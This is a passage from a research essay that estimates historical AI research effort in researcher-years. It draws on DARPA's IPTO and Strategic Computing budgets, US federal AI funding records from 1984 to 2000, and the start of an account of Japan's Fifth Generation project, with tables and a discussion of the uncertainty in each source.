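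If AI means the methods that AI researchers favoured in 1971, DRAGON falls outside it. Defining AI by the task seems better, because a forecaster wants to know how much work people put into making machines understand speech, whichever method succeeded. On that basis, the whole $15 million counts as AI, even under the narrow definition.

### The middle of the 1970s

In 1973 the mathematician James Lighthill wrote a sceptical report on AI for Britain's research council, criticising robotics especially sharply. The Defense Department then set up its own panel, which raised some of the same questions. Its findings informed George Heilmeier, the Pentagon official who later became director of DARPA. The agency moved money out of robotics, which hurt SRI in particular, and into research with a definite military purpose.

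People who knew the field disagreed about how much Lighthill's report affected AI research. James Fleck wrote in 1982 that it had considerably sharpened the focus of the research. Saul Amarel, a leading American AI researcher, said in 1988 that "it didn't affect this country". We can't tell from the budget who was right. Requests for computing were almost level, at $44 million for fiscal 1974 and $43 million for 1975, but these totals included command-and-control technology, which could hide a fall in AI funding.

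If AI funding did fall, it later recovered. The National Research Council reports that DARPA spent $21.6 million on basic AI research in 1984, not counting Strategic Computing. This recorded figure is an end point for the years after 1975.

### A narrow and a broad share

The narrow definition covers research on making machines reason, see, plan, or understand language, and the computers that AI groups bought for that research. The broad definition covers all IPTO funding for the four main AI centres, including their time-sharing and graphics work, as well as Speech Understanding Research.

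In 1965 a researcher-year in a university laboratory cost about $28,000, so the $770,000 for AI at Project MAC paid for about 27 of them. If each of the other three centres had an AI group of the same size, and all the groups stayed that size, the four would together supply about 110 researcher-years annually. Their cost would rise with prices, from about $3.5 million in fiscal 1967 to $5.4 million in 1975. Adding $3 million a year for speech from fiscal 1972 gives the narrow estimate. The broad estimate triples the cost of the centres, because AI took a third of Project MAC.

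| Fiscal year | Narrow AI spending | Narrow share | Broad AI spending | Broad share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1967 | $3.5 million | 20% | $10.6 million | 59% |
| 1972 | $7.7 million | 24% | $17.0 million | 53% |
| 1975 | $8.4 million | 20% | $19.1 million | 44% |

Every figure in this table is inferred. The shares are percentages of the requests. They stay fairly steady because the speech programme and rising prices roughly kept pace with the growth of the office. Round values of 20% and 50% seem fair for the whole period.

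The budget request for fiscal 1971 limits how large the broad share could have been. ILLIAC IV and the ARPANET took more than $10 million of the $27 million requested, leaving less than $17 million, or 63%, for everything else. IPTO also had to pay for graphics, programming languages and other research outside the four centres, and a broad share much above 50% would have left little for them.

The weakest assumption is that the other centres resembled MIT. If each of them spent only half as much on AI, the narrow share in fiscal 1967 would be 12%. If they matched MIT, and Project MAC's budget was really $3 million, it would be 26%. The estimate may also double count some money after 1971, because Carnegie and SRI were both AI centres and speech contractors. Removing their part of the speech money would lower the narrow share for 1972 from 24% to about 20%. The estimate includes nothing for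 the nine smaller universities, and counting their AI spending would raise the share.

Turning the shares into researcher-years requires an average cost per researcher-year. Interpolating evenly between the university costs for 1965 and 1975, and weighting each year by its budget, gives about $39,000.

| | Narrow | Broad |
|---|---|---|
| AI share, fiscal 1964–1975 | 20% | 50% |
| AI spending, fiscal 1964–1975 | $61 million | $152 million |
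| Researcher-years, fiscal 1964–1975 | 1,550 | 3,900 |
| Researcher-years, fiscal 1976–1983 | 1,600 | 4,000 |

At the average cost for American industry, the 1964–1975 figures would be 1,100 and 2,800. The university cost is probably better for this office, although several of the speech contractors were not universities.

The figures for 1976 to 1983 are much less certain. They assume that the narrow count rose steadily from about 170 researcher-years in 1975 to 240 in 1984. The 1984 figure is $21.6 million divided by a university cost of about $90,000 per researcher-year. If AI research instead fell to the four centres' 110 researcher-years when the speech programme ended, then recovered, the narrow total for 1976 to 1983 would be about 1,300. The broad figure keeps the earlier ratio of 50 to 20. That may be too high, because AI was fashionable by 1984 and DARPA may have applied the label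 to work it would once have called something else.

IPTO therefore funded about 3,000 researcher-years of AI before Strategic Computing under the narrow definition, and about 8,000 under the broad one. The narrow figure better measures how many people tried to solve the problems of AI, but the broad one may be fairer for comparison with a modern AI company, where many staff build and run the computing systems the research depends on.

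### People who appear in no budget

Testing the assumed cost per head directly would require a laboratory whose budget and staff are both known. The National Research Council gives the AI budget of Project MAC but not the number of people it supported, and the staff of MIT's first AI project but not its budget.

McCarthy and Marvin Minsky, then assistant professors of mathematics, started that project in September 1957. They had a spoken agreement with Jerome Wiesner, the director of MIT's Research Laboratory of Electronics, which depended on military funding. Wiesner gave them a room, two programmers, a secretary and a keypunch (a machine for preparing punched cards). In return, they agreed to supervise some of the six mathematics graduate students the laboratory had promised to support.

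If the two professors and three of the students each spent half their time on the project, it used 2.5 researcher-years annually, or 4.5 if the programmers are counted as researchers. Even at the 1965 cost of $28,000 per researcher-year, the smaller figure comes to only $70,000 a year, and no agency's accounts would have listed it as AI. Yet the group produced LISP, which became one of the field's most important programming languages.

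Other early AI work is equally hard to find in military budgets. Newell, Herbert Simon and the programmer J.C. Shaw wrote the Logic Theorist, which many people regard as the first successful AI program, almost entirely with money the Air Force gave the RAND Corporation. The Air Force also paid for the computer they ran it on.

Leaving out a few dozen researcher-years hardly changes a total of 3,000, but it can matter a good deal to a forecast like Davidson's, which depends on how many times the total has doubled. If people had done 100 researcher-years of AI research before IPTO began, the total doubled about five times to reach 3,000. If they had done only 50, it doubled about six times. An error of 50 researcher-years in the 1950s therefore changes the number of doublings as much as a factor-of-two error in everything IPTO paid for.

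## What the Strategic Computing Initiative spent, and on what

In October 1983 DARPA set out Strategic Computing, a ten-year programme that would add new money to the computing research IPTO already funded. DARPA spent about $1 billion on the programme. Probably between 13% and 40% of that went to AI, depending mostly on how one counts the programme's military applications.

The founding plan, DARPA's *Strategic Computing* (1983), proposed a new generation of computers for "certain critical problems in defense". Robert Kahn, then director of IPTO, pictured the programme as a pyramid. Infrastructure, such as shared equipment and a chip-making service for researchers, formed the base. Above it came chips, then computer architectures, then AI, and advances in each layer were supposed to make the next one possible. Robert Cooper, the director of DARPA, insisted on adding military applications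 at the top because he doubted that Congress would pay for a "technology base" alone. The plan had three such applications: a driverless land vehicle, an assistant for fighter pilots, and a system to help naval commanders plan.

### Where the billion comes from

*Strategic Computing* (Roland and Shiman, 2002), the standard history, opens by stating that DARPA spent "an extra $1 billion" between 1983 and 1993 to achieve machine intelligence. Others, including the defence policy website War on the Rocks, repeat the sum as fact, but there is little evidence for it. Although DARPA commissioned the book and promised Roland and Shiman access to its records, they report in an endnote that they never found an accounting of the programme's cost in almost four years of research.

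In 1998, after the contract for the history had ended, Roland made a freedom-of-information request asking how much money the programme had received, from what sources, and how DARPA had spent it. The Defense Department sent back two undated lists. A four-page list itemised $41,817,979 for fiscal years 1983 to 1986, and a 44-page list itemised $958,599,796.68 for 1984 to 1993. Together they total $1,000,417,775.68 over eleven fiscal years. Only one item, $601,984 for an experimental computer at Columbia University, dates from before fiscal 1984.

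The figure is less accurate than the cents suggest. Neither list shows whether the sums are obligations or expenditures, though the difference should be small over a whole programme. The lists also do not identify the appropriations or transfers that supplied the money.

Secret funding is harder to judge. Congress publishes the total for an agency such as DARPA, but part of it pays for secret programmes that the public documents do not identify. Some of Strategic Computing's budget went to such programmes, and the initiative also received secret money from elsewhere. Elias Kallis, who had managed IPTO's programme accounts, told the historians that the two amounts were about equal, but he gave no documents to support this.

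DARPA's annual budgets offer a partial check on the billion-dollar total. Its submissions to Congress list Strategic Computing under project code ST-10, which also heads the longer of Roland's two lists. The budgets for fiscal 1984 to 1989, some of them estimates, add up to about $580 million. That leaves $380 million to $420 million for 1990 to 1993, or roughly $95 million to $105 million a year, depending on whether the shorter list belongs to the same account. Roland and Shiman report separately that the budget had fallen below $100 million by 1990. The total therefore looks about right, although nobody has published the accounts that would confirm it.

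### Plan and outcome

The $1 billion total does not show the large gap between what DARPA planned for each year and what the programme received. The table gives both in millions of current dollars. By this time, fiscal years began in October.

| Fiscal year | Original plan | Later request, estimate or target | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1984 | | | 49.1 |
| 1985 | 95 | 72 | 68.2 |
| 1986 | 150 | 142 | 116 allocated, 104 usable |
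| 1987 | 150 | 124 | 102.3 |
| 1988 | 150 | | 132 |
| 1989 | 150 | 126 | |

Sources give five different sums for fiscal 1985 alone. The plan called for $95 million. In February 1985, partway through the fiscal year, DARPA's *Justification of Estimates for Fiscal Year 1986* (1985) put the figure at $72 million. Roland and Shiman give $68.2 million as the actual spending but also cite a later DARPA report that put it at $62.9 million. The fifth sum, $63.2 million, appears in one of their notes and is probably a misprint, because the amounts listed beside it for industry, universities and government laboratories add up to $68.2 million.

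For 1986, the administration asked Congress for $142 million, but DARPA could use only $104 million for the programme. The Senate Armed Services Committee recommended cutting $42 million from the request, and a group of senators led by Jeff Bingaman, Edward Kennedy and John Glenn got the money restored. In January 1986 DARPA still seemed likely to receive the full request. Two months later the allocation was $116 million, of which Congress had reserved $12 million for a new computing centre at Syracuse University. Treating the request as spending would therefore overstate the year's figure by more than a third.

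From 1985 to 1988 the programme received about $407 million, three-quarters of the $545 million in the original plan. In April 1985 Kahn had proposed going beyond that plan, with budgets that would reach $284 million a year by 1991. The most the programme ever received in a year was $132 million, in 1988.

In the formula for researcher-years, the fraction spent is therefore about 1 if the starting point is the $1 billion figure and about 0.75 if it is the annual plan. At $150 million a year, that plan would have cost over $1.3 billion by 1993 if it had continued.

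### Why the money fell short

Most of the shortfall in 1985 came from moving research to other budgets. President Reagan had started the Strategic Defense Initiative, a separate programme to develop defences against nuclear missiles, and its managers took over DARPA's work on chips made of gallium arsenide, a faster alternative to silicon. DARPA also moved research on optical signal processing from Strategic Computing to its electronic sciences budget. Since this work continued elsewhere, the drop in the programme's budget doesn't measure a drop in research. The transfers also had little effect on AI, because the work that moved was on chips and optics.

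The cuts of 1986 reduced research. Congress first took $47.5 million from DARPA as part of a general reduction in defence research. In December 1985 Reagan signed the Gramm-Rudman-Hollings Act, which imposed automatic spending cuts to balance the federal budget by 1990. The Defense Department had to absorb half of the $11.7 billion cut for fiscal 1986. Reagan exempted military personnel and the Strategic Defense Initiative, so everything else in the department lost more.

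DARPA's technical offices lost $121 million in total, and 62% of this came from the computing offices, IPTO and the office that ran most of Strategic Computing's applications. DARPA merged the two that year. James Tegnalia, the agency's acting director in late 1985, preferred weapons to computers and held back money already budgeted for the programme. In January 1986 he was still withholding $5.5 million of that year's budget. Strategic Computing also competed for funds with other projects, including a proposed aircraft that could fly into the stratosphere. DARPA spent $100 million on the aircraft in 1987, almost exactly what it spent on Strategic Computing.

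Some money came back from the missile-defence programme. Stephen Squires, who ran the work on computer architectures, persuaded the Strategic Defense Initiative to contribute $15.2 million in 1987 and more in each later year, for a planned total of $209.2 million by 1992. One IBM contract cost $7.8 million over three years, of which DARPA paid only $2 million. Strategic Computing's budget therefore understates the architecture work its managers directed. Adding the missile-defence budget to a tally of DARPA's projects could count the same contract twice.

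### What the money bought

The best breakdown is for fiscal 1986. Roland and Shiman give the budgets for AI and architectures, and the total for Strategic Computing within the merged computing office. The remaining figures are calculated by subtraction. Because the budget reviews used as sources were held in different months, the last two lines are approximate.

| Part of the programme, fiscal 1986 | $ million | Share |
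|---|---|---|
| AI in the technology base | 19.8 | 19% |
| Computer architectures | 24.9 | 24% |
| Other work in the computing office, mainly applications and infrastructure | 38.7 | 37% |
| Work in other DARPA offices, mainly chips and some applications | 20.6 | 20% |
| Total | 104.0 | 100% |

The *technology base* was the general research in AI, architectures and chips, as distinct from the applications built on it. Its AI part covered speech recognition, natural language, computer vision and expert systems. In 1987 the AI part received $22.9 million, 22% of the programme's money. Over the two years together, the programme, whose declared goal was machine intelligence, gave 21% of its money to research it called AI.

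DARPA spent more on AI research outside Strategic Computing than within it. DARPA's *Amended FY 1988/1989 Biennial Budget Justification of Estimates* (1988) lists a separate project, Intelligent Systems, which received $26.6 million in 1987 for basic research in AI and robotics. Strategic Computing's budget alone therefore understates DARPA's AI effort in the 1980s. The two programmes were not strictly separate, because DARPA meant to pass promising work from Intelligent Systems to Strategic Computing. Craig Fields, a senior DARPA official, later worried that the agency would seem to be "being paid twice" for the same research.

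The architectures budget paid for computers that used many processors at once. The best known were the Connection Machine, built by Thinking Machines, and Carnegie Mellon University's Warp. Squires protected these prototypes from the cuts, and their 1986 budget fell only from $19.5 million to $18.7 million. The budget for software, programming tools and performance studies fell from $20.8 million to $6.2 million.

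DARPA originally intended many of the parallel machines to run the symbolic programs that AI researchers wrote at the time, which is a reason to count them as AI. But by 1987 Squires was adapting them to numerical work and general use. The cuts also stopped DARPA from buying enough copies, so the driverless vehicle and some of the battle-management projects did not get the parallel machines they were supposed to get. The estimates here exclude architectures for the same reason they exclude the ILLIAC IV supercomputer. Including them would add about 22 percentage points to the AI share for 1986 and 1987.

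Infrastructure spending is easier to classify as a whole than to split between AI and other work. The chip-making service, MOSIS, produced experimental chips for more than 100 organisations and handled about 2,000 designs in 1987, few of which can have been for AI. But infrastructure money also bought computers for AI researchers. Because the full cost per researcher-year includes a laboratory's computers, dividing the AI budget alone by that cost gives slightly too few researchers.

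Other spending had no connection with AI. By 1988 the programme included applied mathematics, with projects on turbulent flow and on a "digital wind tunnel" for aircraft flying at 25 times the speed of sound. None of these projects was an attempt to make a machine reason or see, though they may have been good uses of a fast computer.

### AI inside the applications

The estimate for IPTO defined AI by the task, and by the same rule much of the work on the applications was AI. It seems wrong to count only the AI line of the technology base, because that would exclude the work of the engineers who programmed a vehicle to find its way along a road.

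The Autonomous Land Vehicle, built by the defence company Martin Marietta near Denver, had to interpret camera images, plan a route and steer. In an early version, when the vision program detected only one edge of the road, it turned the camera towards the missing edge. The navigation program, using the same image, turned the whole vehicle at the same time. The camera overshot and lost the other edge, the programs repeated the correction in the opposite direction, and the vehicle swung from side to side until it left the road. Coordinating perception and control is an AI problem, even though the people who worked on it were on an applications contract.

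Pilot's Associate used even more AI. According to the Good Science Project, a science-policy organisation, early studies divided the system into five expert systems to plan the mission, monitor the aircraft, assess the situation, advise on tactics and communicate with the pilot. In a demonstration in March 1988, Lockheed's version handled a stuck fuel valve, replanned the mission and advised on evasive action. The computing for 30 minutes of flight took 180 minutes.

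The naval battle-management project also consisted largely of expert systems. One of them, FRESH, monitored the readiness of the Pacific Fleet's ships and helped to assign them, and by 1987 the project's system could do in 90 minutes what took the staff 15 hours. Carnegie Mellon built another system for the aircraft carrier *Carl Vinson*. The university's researchers had no security clearance, so they had to develop it with false data and guess what the Navy's real data looked like. This was inefficient, but it still counts as AI research effort.

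DARPA added four more applications by 1987: planning for land battles, interpreting radar images, interpreting reconnaissance photographs, and "smart" weapons that could find their own targets. The Army, the Air Force and the Central Intelligence Agency shared the cost of some of these, so the programme's accounts record only part of the work.

Counting every dollar would overstate the research effort. The application budgets covered vehicles, sensors, displays and tests, and contractors' engineers spent much of their time connecting equipment. The full cost per researcher-year includes only an ordinary amount of equipment, so dividing a budget by it overestimates how many people worked on an application with unusually expensive hardware.

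### A low and a high share

Pilot's Associate is the only application for which these sources record the price of the main contracts. In February 1986 DARPA awarded $13.2 million to a team led by Lockheed and $8.8 million to one led by McDonnell Aircraft, a total of $22 million. Spread over the roughly three years planned for the main demonstrations, that is $7.3 million a year. Each company also paid half the cost of its own work, because it hoped the work would help it win a large contract for a new fighter. If the $22 million was only DARPA's half, as the Good Science Project interprets it, Pilot's Associate employed about twice as many people as DARPA's money could have paid for.

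If each of the three original applications cost DARPA as much as Pilot's Associate, together they would have taken $22 million a year. This is a guess, but it fits within the $38.7 million that remains in the computing office's 1986 budget after subtracting AI and architectures. Adding the $22 million to the AI spending in the technology base gives an AI share of 42% for 1986 and 1987, or roughly 40%. Treating the whole $38.7 million as AI would raise the 1986 share to 56%, which is too high because it leaves nothing in the office's budget for infrastructure.

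These shares can't be applied to the whole billion, because more than half of it came after fiscal 1988, when DARPA was turning away from AI. Jacob Schwartz, a mathematician who took over the computing office in late 1987, thought that the field lacked the ideas it needed and that money would not produce them. DARPA's total budget for AI and robotics, including both Strategic Computing and the basic programme, fell from $47 million in 1987 to less than $31 million in 1989. The basic programme supplied $21.8 million of the 1989 total, so Strategic Computing can have supplied only about $9 million, or 7% of its estimated budget for that year.

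The applications shrank too. Schwartz ended DARPA's funding for the land vehicle, Pilot's Associate moved to another DARPA office with a different budget, and the Army was taking over the land-battle project. Strategic Computing gradually became part of a new programme for high-performance computing.

The table below gives three estimates for 1984 to 1993. The low estimate counts only AI in the technology base. It assumes a fifth of the budget for 1984 and 1985, and uses the recorded sums for 1986 and 1987, $23 million for 1988, and $9 million a year from 1989. The middle estimate adds the applications, at a fifth of the budget for 1984 and 1985, $22 million a year from 1986 to 1988, and half that from 1989. The high estimate applies the 40% share to every year.

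| | Low | Middle | High |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI share | 13% | 28% | 40% |
| AI spending | $130 million | $280 million | $400 million |
| Researcher-years | 1,000 | 2,200 | 3,200 |

The estimates of researcher-years use a full cost of $125,000 per researcher per year. Interpolating between the costs for 1985 and 1995 gives about $105,000 for a university laboratory in 1988 and $140,000 for industry. In 1985, universities received 41% of the programme's money, industry 47% and government laboratories 12%, so a figure between the two costs is reasonable. Dividing the whole $1 billion by $125,000 would give 8,000 researcher-years, more than three times the middle estimate.

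The middle estimate best matches the narrow definition of AI used for IPTO, because it defines AI by the task. It is weakest after 1988. Halving the applications is a guess, and the recorded AI budget may have fallen further than actual spending on AI research. Squires's 1989 plan placed machine intelligence under software, so some AI work may have continued without being labelled AI. But the high estimate ignores the recorded fall in AI spending, which is too large to leave out.

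The number of graduates is a weak check on the assumed costs. In 1988 DARPA estimated that the programme had helped to produce 100 doctorates and 120 master's degrees in computer science. If universities received 41% of the money throughout, they had received about $190 million by then, enough for about 1,900 researcher-years in all subjects at $100,000 each. A doctoral student who works half time on research for five years supplies 2.5 researcher-years, so the 100 doctorates would account for about 250 of the 1,900. That share is low but believable, since many students in the programme would not have finished by 1988, and universities also employed staff.

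Roland and Shiman conclude that Strategic Computing was "a pot of money used to nourish the technology base", rather than the coordinated attempt at machine intelligence that DARPA had promised. This is hard to reconcile with the opening sentence of their book, which describes the whole billion as going towards machine intelligence. Their conclusion is the better guide for measuring AI effort, because a chip designer funded by the programme was not doing AI research just because DARPA's aim was machine intelligence. The projects therefore have to be classified one by one.

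The verdict is not a reason to discount the AI work, because failed attempts count in full in a forecast such as Davidson's. The land vehicle never performed as planned, and DARPA never got the general-purpose expert system it wanted, but people spent years trying to build both.

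## Counting AI across the US government, 1984 to 2000

Figures for AI funding by US agencies other than DARPA begin in 1984. Goldstein (1992) compiled AI research funding across the federal government for fiscal 1984 to 1988, and the National Research Council reprinted the results. Over those five years the government spent $1,046 million on AI including Strategic Computing, or $611 million without it. After 1988, the evidence consists of budget lines that agencies renamed, merged and redefined, none of which measures the same thing as Goldstein's totals.

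### Who paid

Goldstein gives annual totals with and without Strategic Computing. The difference is the amount Goldstein attributes to that programme each year. The table is in millions of current dollars.

| | 1984 | 1985 | 1986 | 1987 | 1988 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DARPA, outside Strategic Computing | 28.6 | 49.1 | 63 | 87.5 | 72 |
| Rest of the Defense Department | 11 | 20.5 | 38.5 | 41 | 42 |
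| Agencies outside the Defense Department | 17 | 24.5 | 34.5 | 36.5 | 45 |
| Total without Strategic Computing | 56.6 | 94.1 | 136 | 165 | 159 |
| Strategic Computing | 49 | 63 | 116 | 92 | 115 |
| Total with Strategic Computing | 105.6 | 157.1 | 252 | 257 | 274 |

In 1988 DARPA supplied 68% of US government funding for AI if the Strategic Computing programme is counted as AI, and 45% if it is not.

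Goldstein's tables, as reprinted, combine the other funders into two groups, with no separate figures for the National Science Foundation, the National Institutes of Health, NASA or the Navy. Some projects also had more than one sponsor. DENDRAL, a Stanford program that worked out the structure of organic molecules, began in 1965 partly on a NASA grant, and DARPA later funded it too.

Goldstein also separates basic from applied research:

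| | Basic, 1984 | Basic, 1988 | Applied, 1984 | Applied, 1988 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DARPA, outside Strategic Computing | 21.6 | 36 | 7 | 36 |
| Rest of the Defense Department | 10.5 | 15 | 0.5 | 27 |
| Agencies outside the Defense Department | 12 | 35 | 5 | 10 |
| Strategic Computing | 0 | 0 | 49 | 115 |
| Total | 44.1 | 86 | 61.5 | 188 |

By 1988 agencies outside the Defense Department were spending almost as much on basic AI research as DARPA was. The armed services' applied spending rose even faster, from almost nothing to $27 million. Some of this probably covered their share of the cost of DARPA's projects.

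The estimate for IPTO used only DARPA's $21.6 million of basic research in 1984 as its end point, leaving out the $7 million of applied research. Including the applied work raises DARPA's 1984 effort from about 240 researcher-years to about 300, and the narrow estimate for fiscal 1976 to 1983 from 1,600 to about 1,900.

### One programme, several AI figures

Goldstein counted almost all of Strategic Computing as AI. The sums in the first column below are close to the programme's total budget and several times its budget line for AI.

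| Fiscal year | Goldstein's figure ($ million) | Programme's recorded total | AI in the technology base |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1984 | 49 | 49.1 | |
| 1985 | 63 | 68.2 | |
| 1986 | 116 | 116 allocated, 104 usable | 19.8 |
| 1987 | 92 | 102.3 | 22.9 |
| 1988 | 115 | 132 | |

Goldstein's figure for 1985 agrees with a later DARPA report, which gave $62.9 million. The figure for 1986 equals the full allocation, so it apparently includes the $12 million reserved for Syracuse University. The figures for 1987 and 1988 are 10% and 13% below the recorded totals. The differences could reflect budgets drawn up at a different date, or a decision to leave some projects out.

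Goldstein's figures at least reflect the funding the programme received rather than the amount officials requested. Officials were seeking $95 million for 1985, as Schwartz reported in *DOD Strategic Computing to get $95M in Funding* (1984).

The large differences come from the unit of classification. Goldstein seems to have classified whole programmes, and DARPA had presented Strategic Computing as a programme for machine intelligence. DARPA's managers classified individual projects, counting a speech recogniser as AI but a parallel computer as architecture. For 1986 the first method gives $116 million and the second $19.8 million. Adding an estimate of the AI work inside the military applications to the second figure gives about $42 million, which is the best of the three for estimating the number of researchers.

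Classifying by programme also distorts the split between basic and applied research. DARPA budgeted Strategic Computing as applied research, so including it raises the applied share of federal AI funding in 1984 from 22% to 58%. University research on speech and vision counted as applied because of its budget heading. The National Research Council concedes that such categories are "somewhat arbitrary and subject to political influence".

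Goldstein's other DARPA figures may be broad too. Goldstein gives $44 million for basic AI research in 1987, but Intelligent Systems, DARPA's basic AI project, received $26.6 million that year. The figures for 1988 are much closer. Roland and Shiman report that funding for the basic AI programme fell by $13 million to $21.8 million in 1989, which implies about $35 million in 1988, compared with Goldstein's $36 million.

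The 1987 discrepancy could lower the government's total for that year, excluding Strategic Computing, from $165 million to $104 million if Intelligent Systems was all the AI that DARPA funded outside Strategic Computing. The lower figure is probably an underestimate, because other DARPA offices also paid for AI.

Even DARPA's internal categories changed. When the agency merged two computing offices in 1986, the new office's "machine intelligence" area took in a $7 million robotics programme from one of them. Anyone following the AI budget across the merger would see an increase, although the merger itself added no research.

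### Researcher-years, 1984 to 1988

The $611 million outside Strategic Computing paid for about 5,500 researcher-years, using the university cost for basic research and the industrial cost for applied research. DARPA funded about 2,700 of them and the other agencies 2,800. Goldstein's DARPA figures may be too broad in 1987, and if they are too broad to the same extent in every year, the total could be about a third lower.

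Strategic Computing adds about 1,400 researcher-years for the same period under the middle estimate of its AI share, or 3,500 if the whole programme counts. Counting only DARPA would change the total by more than this difference of 2,100.

Including or excluding Strategic Computing makes little difference to a forecaster who needs only growth rates for these years. Federal AI funding grew by about 27% a year in nominal terms with the programme and 29% without it. Extending the series past 1988 is more difficult.

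### From AI to high-performance computing

Around 1990, much of the work Goldstein had counted as AI got a new name. In September 1989 the White House science office published a plan for a federal programme in high-performance computing. The programme's four parts were faster computers, software to run on them, a national research network, and basic research with training. AI was not one of them. The Committee on Physical, Mathematical, and Engineering Sciences, a group of officials from several agencies, kept the same four parts in its budget report for fiscal 1993.

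The White House asked for $638 million for fiscal 1992, an increase of $149 million. Agencies were already spending the other $489 million on work they now reported under a common heading.

By 1990, Stephen Squires at DARPA had gathered Strategic Computing's architectures, chips and infrastructure into what was in effect a separate high-performance computing programme. The Connection Machine, which Goldstein's method counts as AI, was now grouped with machines for scientific calculation. Strategic Computing was left with five areas of general research, of which only vision and speech were clearly AI. It ended in June 1993.

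GAO's *High Performance Computing* (1993) reports that the government budgeted $800 million for the new initiative that year, including $275 million for the agency, which had just gone back to the name ARPA. Very little of ARPA's share may have been for AI, so its closeness to Goldstein's 1988 AI total of $274 million is not evidence that AI funding held steady over those five years.

The report's main criticism was that ARPA would probably miss its goal of a thousandfold increase in useful computing power by 1996 unless it put more emphasis on system software, meaning operating systems and programming tools. Following GAO's advice would not have brought much money back to AI, because system software makes parallel computers usable but does not enable them to see or reason.

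The meaning of the new category soon changed. A follow-up GAO report with the same main title, *High Performance Computing*, describes how the administration widened the programme in 1993 to include applications for the "information superhighway", the planned national network of computers. A rise in the programme's budget after 1993 could therefore reflect its wider scope.

### What remained under the name of AI

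DARPA kept funding AI. Barry Boehm, who took over the computing office in November 1989, restored the AI money that Jacob Schwartz had cut, though Roland and Shiman do not say how much. In 1991 DARPA split the office in two and put AI in the half responsible for software. From then on, AI and software often shared a budget line.

The National Research Council describes two budget lines that combined AI with other work. Intelligent Systems and Software received roughly $60 million in 1995, but this also paid for software development tools, manufacturing automation and engineering design. The information sciences budget, which supported basic research, fell from $35 million to $22 million between 1991 and 1996. It covered microelectronics and human-computer interfaces as well as machine learning, reasoning and speech.

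If the information sciences budget fell evenly, the two lines together came to about $85 million in 1995, and AI can only have been part of that. DARPA also funded AI through a programme for combining information from different databases, but the Council gives no figure for it. The fall in information sciences is weak evidence of a decline in AI, because DARPA could have moved the same researchers to an applied line.

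Searching the budget for "artificial intelligence" would miss some AI research because it had no AI heading. In 1993, for example, the federal Technology Reinvestment Project awarded money to Dragon Systems, the speech recognition company founded by James and Janet Baker, to put continuous speech recognition on desktop and hand-held computers. This work counts as AI research under the task definition.

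### The Pentagon's own category

The Defense Department used its own category, "machine intelligence and robotics", in the list of critical technologies it sent to Congress each year. Air Force Magazine's *Funding for Critical Technologies* (1991) reproduces the sums. The department budgeted $551 million for the category from fiscal 1987 to 1991, including $162 million for 1991. It planned to request between $142 million and $146 million in each of the next six years.

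This category differs from Goldstein's, although both cover the whole department. Subtracting the 1991 figure from the five-year total leaves $389 million for 1987 to 1990. Goldstein counts $450 million of defence AI for 1987 and 1988 alone with Strategic Computing, and $243 million without it. The Pentagon must have put much of Strategic Computing elsewhere, most likely under "high-performance computing", which had its own row.

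Officials planned to raise funding for high-performance computing from $108 million in 1991 to $350 million in 1997, while funding for machine intelligence fell slightly. But the boundaries between budget categories were loose. In 1991, "signal and image processing" received $221 million and "data fusion", which combines readings from several sensors, received $96 million. A program that finds tanks in a radar image could belong to either of these categories or to machine intelligence.

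The category has other faults as a measure of AI. It includes robotics and missile-defence money, and its figures after 1991 are budget requests, which can differ from the final amounts. For 1991, the department requested $116 million and ended with $162 million. Congress may have added money, or officials may have moved projects into the category between one year's list and the next.

### The years without a figure

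No year after 1988 has a usable total for the whole government.

| Fiscal years | Best figure | What is missing |
|---|---|---|
| 1989 | Less than $31 million, DARPA's computing office | All other agencies |
| 1990 | None for the year, only a share of the Pentagon's $389 million for 1987–1990 | A separate figure, and agencies outside the Pentagon |
| 1991 | $162 million, Pentagon | Agencies outside the Pentagon |
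| 1992–1997 | $142 million to $146 million a year, Pentagon | Actual spending, and agencies outside the Pentagon |
| 1998–2000 | None | Everything |

A rough guess is still possible for 1989 to 2000. The low estimate is $1.4 billion, or $118 million a year, with DARPA held at $31 million and all other agencies at Goldstein's 1988 level. The high estimate is $2.2 billion. It also holds the agencies outside the Pentagon at their 1988 level, but uses the Pentagon's category for defence. For that category, it takes the 1987–1990 average for 1989 and 1990, assumes that Congress granted the later requests, and extends the last request to 2000.

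If a researcher-year cost $145,000, midway between the university and industrial costs for the mid-1990s, the government funded between 10,000 and 15,000 researcher-years of AI in these twelve years. The estimates for 1964 to 1988 add up to about 10,000, although they omit agencies other than ARPA before 1984. These twelve years, which are the worst documented, may therefore account for more than half of the American total. The weakest assumption is that the other agencies' AI funding stayed at its 1988 level, since it had been growing quickly until then.

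Both estimates already include most of Strategic Computing's AI work after 1988. Adding the programme's full $280 million to them would count up to $100 million twice.

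## Japan's Fifth Generation project, where both money and staff are known

Japan's Fifth Generation project allows a direct check on the cost of a researcher-year, because both its budget and its staff numbers are on record. The project cost about ¥54 billion over eleven years. In 1991 about 590 people worked on it, at a cost of ¥12 million each, or roughly $90,000. The best-known figures imply $417,000 per person, mainly because they leave out staff at the manufacturers.

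### ICOT and its contractors

The Ministry of International Trade and Industry (MITI) ran the project through the Institute for New Generation Computer Technology (ICOT), a central laboratory in Tokyo that MITI and private companies founded in 1982. *Japanese Cooperative R&D Projects in Software Technology* (Cusumano, 1989) lists eight companies that lent researchers to ICOT: Fujitsu, Hitachi, NEC, Toshiba, Mitsubishi, Oki, Matsushita and Sharp. The companies declined to contribute money because the work was risky and had no obvious commercial use. The government paid for the staff they sent, and the project's accounts therefore contain no money promised by industry.

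Researchers normally spent three years at ICOT and then returned to their companies. ICOT had 50 researchers at the start and 90 in 1989. If the number rose steadily in between, ICOT's own laboratory supplied about 800 researcher-years over the life of the project.

Cusumano writes that most of the research was meant to happen in ICOT's common laboratories, with some sponsored work at individual firms. By the final stage, most of the people were at subcontractors. Uchida (1994), in *General Report of the FGCS Follow-on Project*, an account from inside ICOT, gives 90 members of the institute and 500 people at its subcontractors in fiscal 1991, or 85% of the total at subcontractors. *Report on FGCS Project*, one of the assessments that foreign scientists wrote in 1992, describes the manufacturers as "providers of human resources and as subcontractors". A count of ICOT's own staff therefore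 leaves out the manufacturers' work as subcontractors.

### The budget, and the sums people expected

Kahaner's *Fifth Generation Computer System (FGCS) summary* (1993) reproduces the budget for each stage from an account by Koichi Furukawa of Keio University. Uchida also covers the two years of a follow-on project, which adapted ICOT's software to ordinary computers. Japanese fiscal years begin in April.

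| Stage | Fiscal years | Budget (¥ billion) | Average per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Initial | 1982–1984 | 8 | 2.7 |
| Intermediate | 1985–1988 | 22 | 5.5 |
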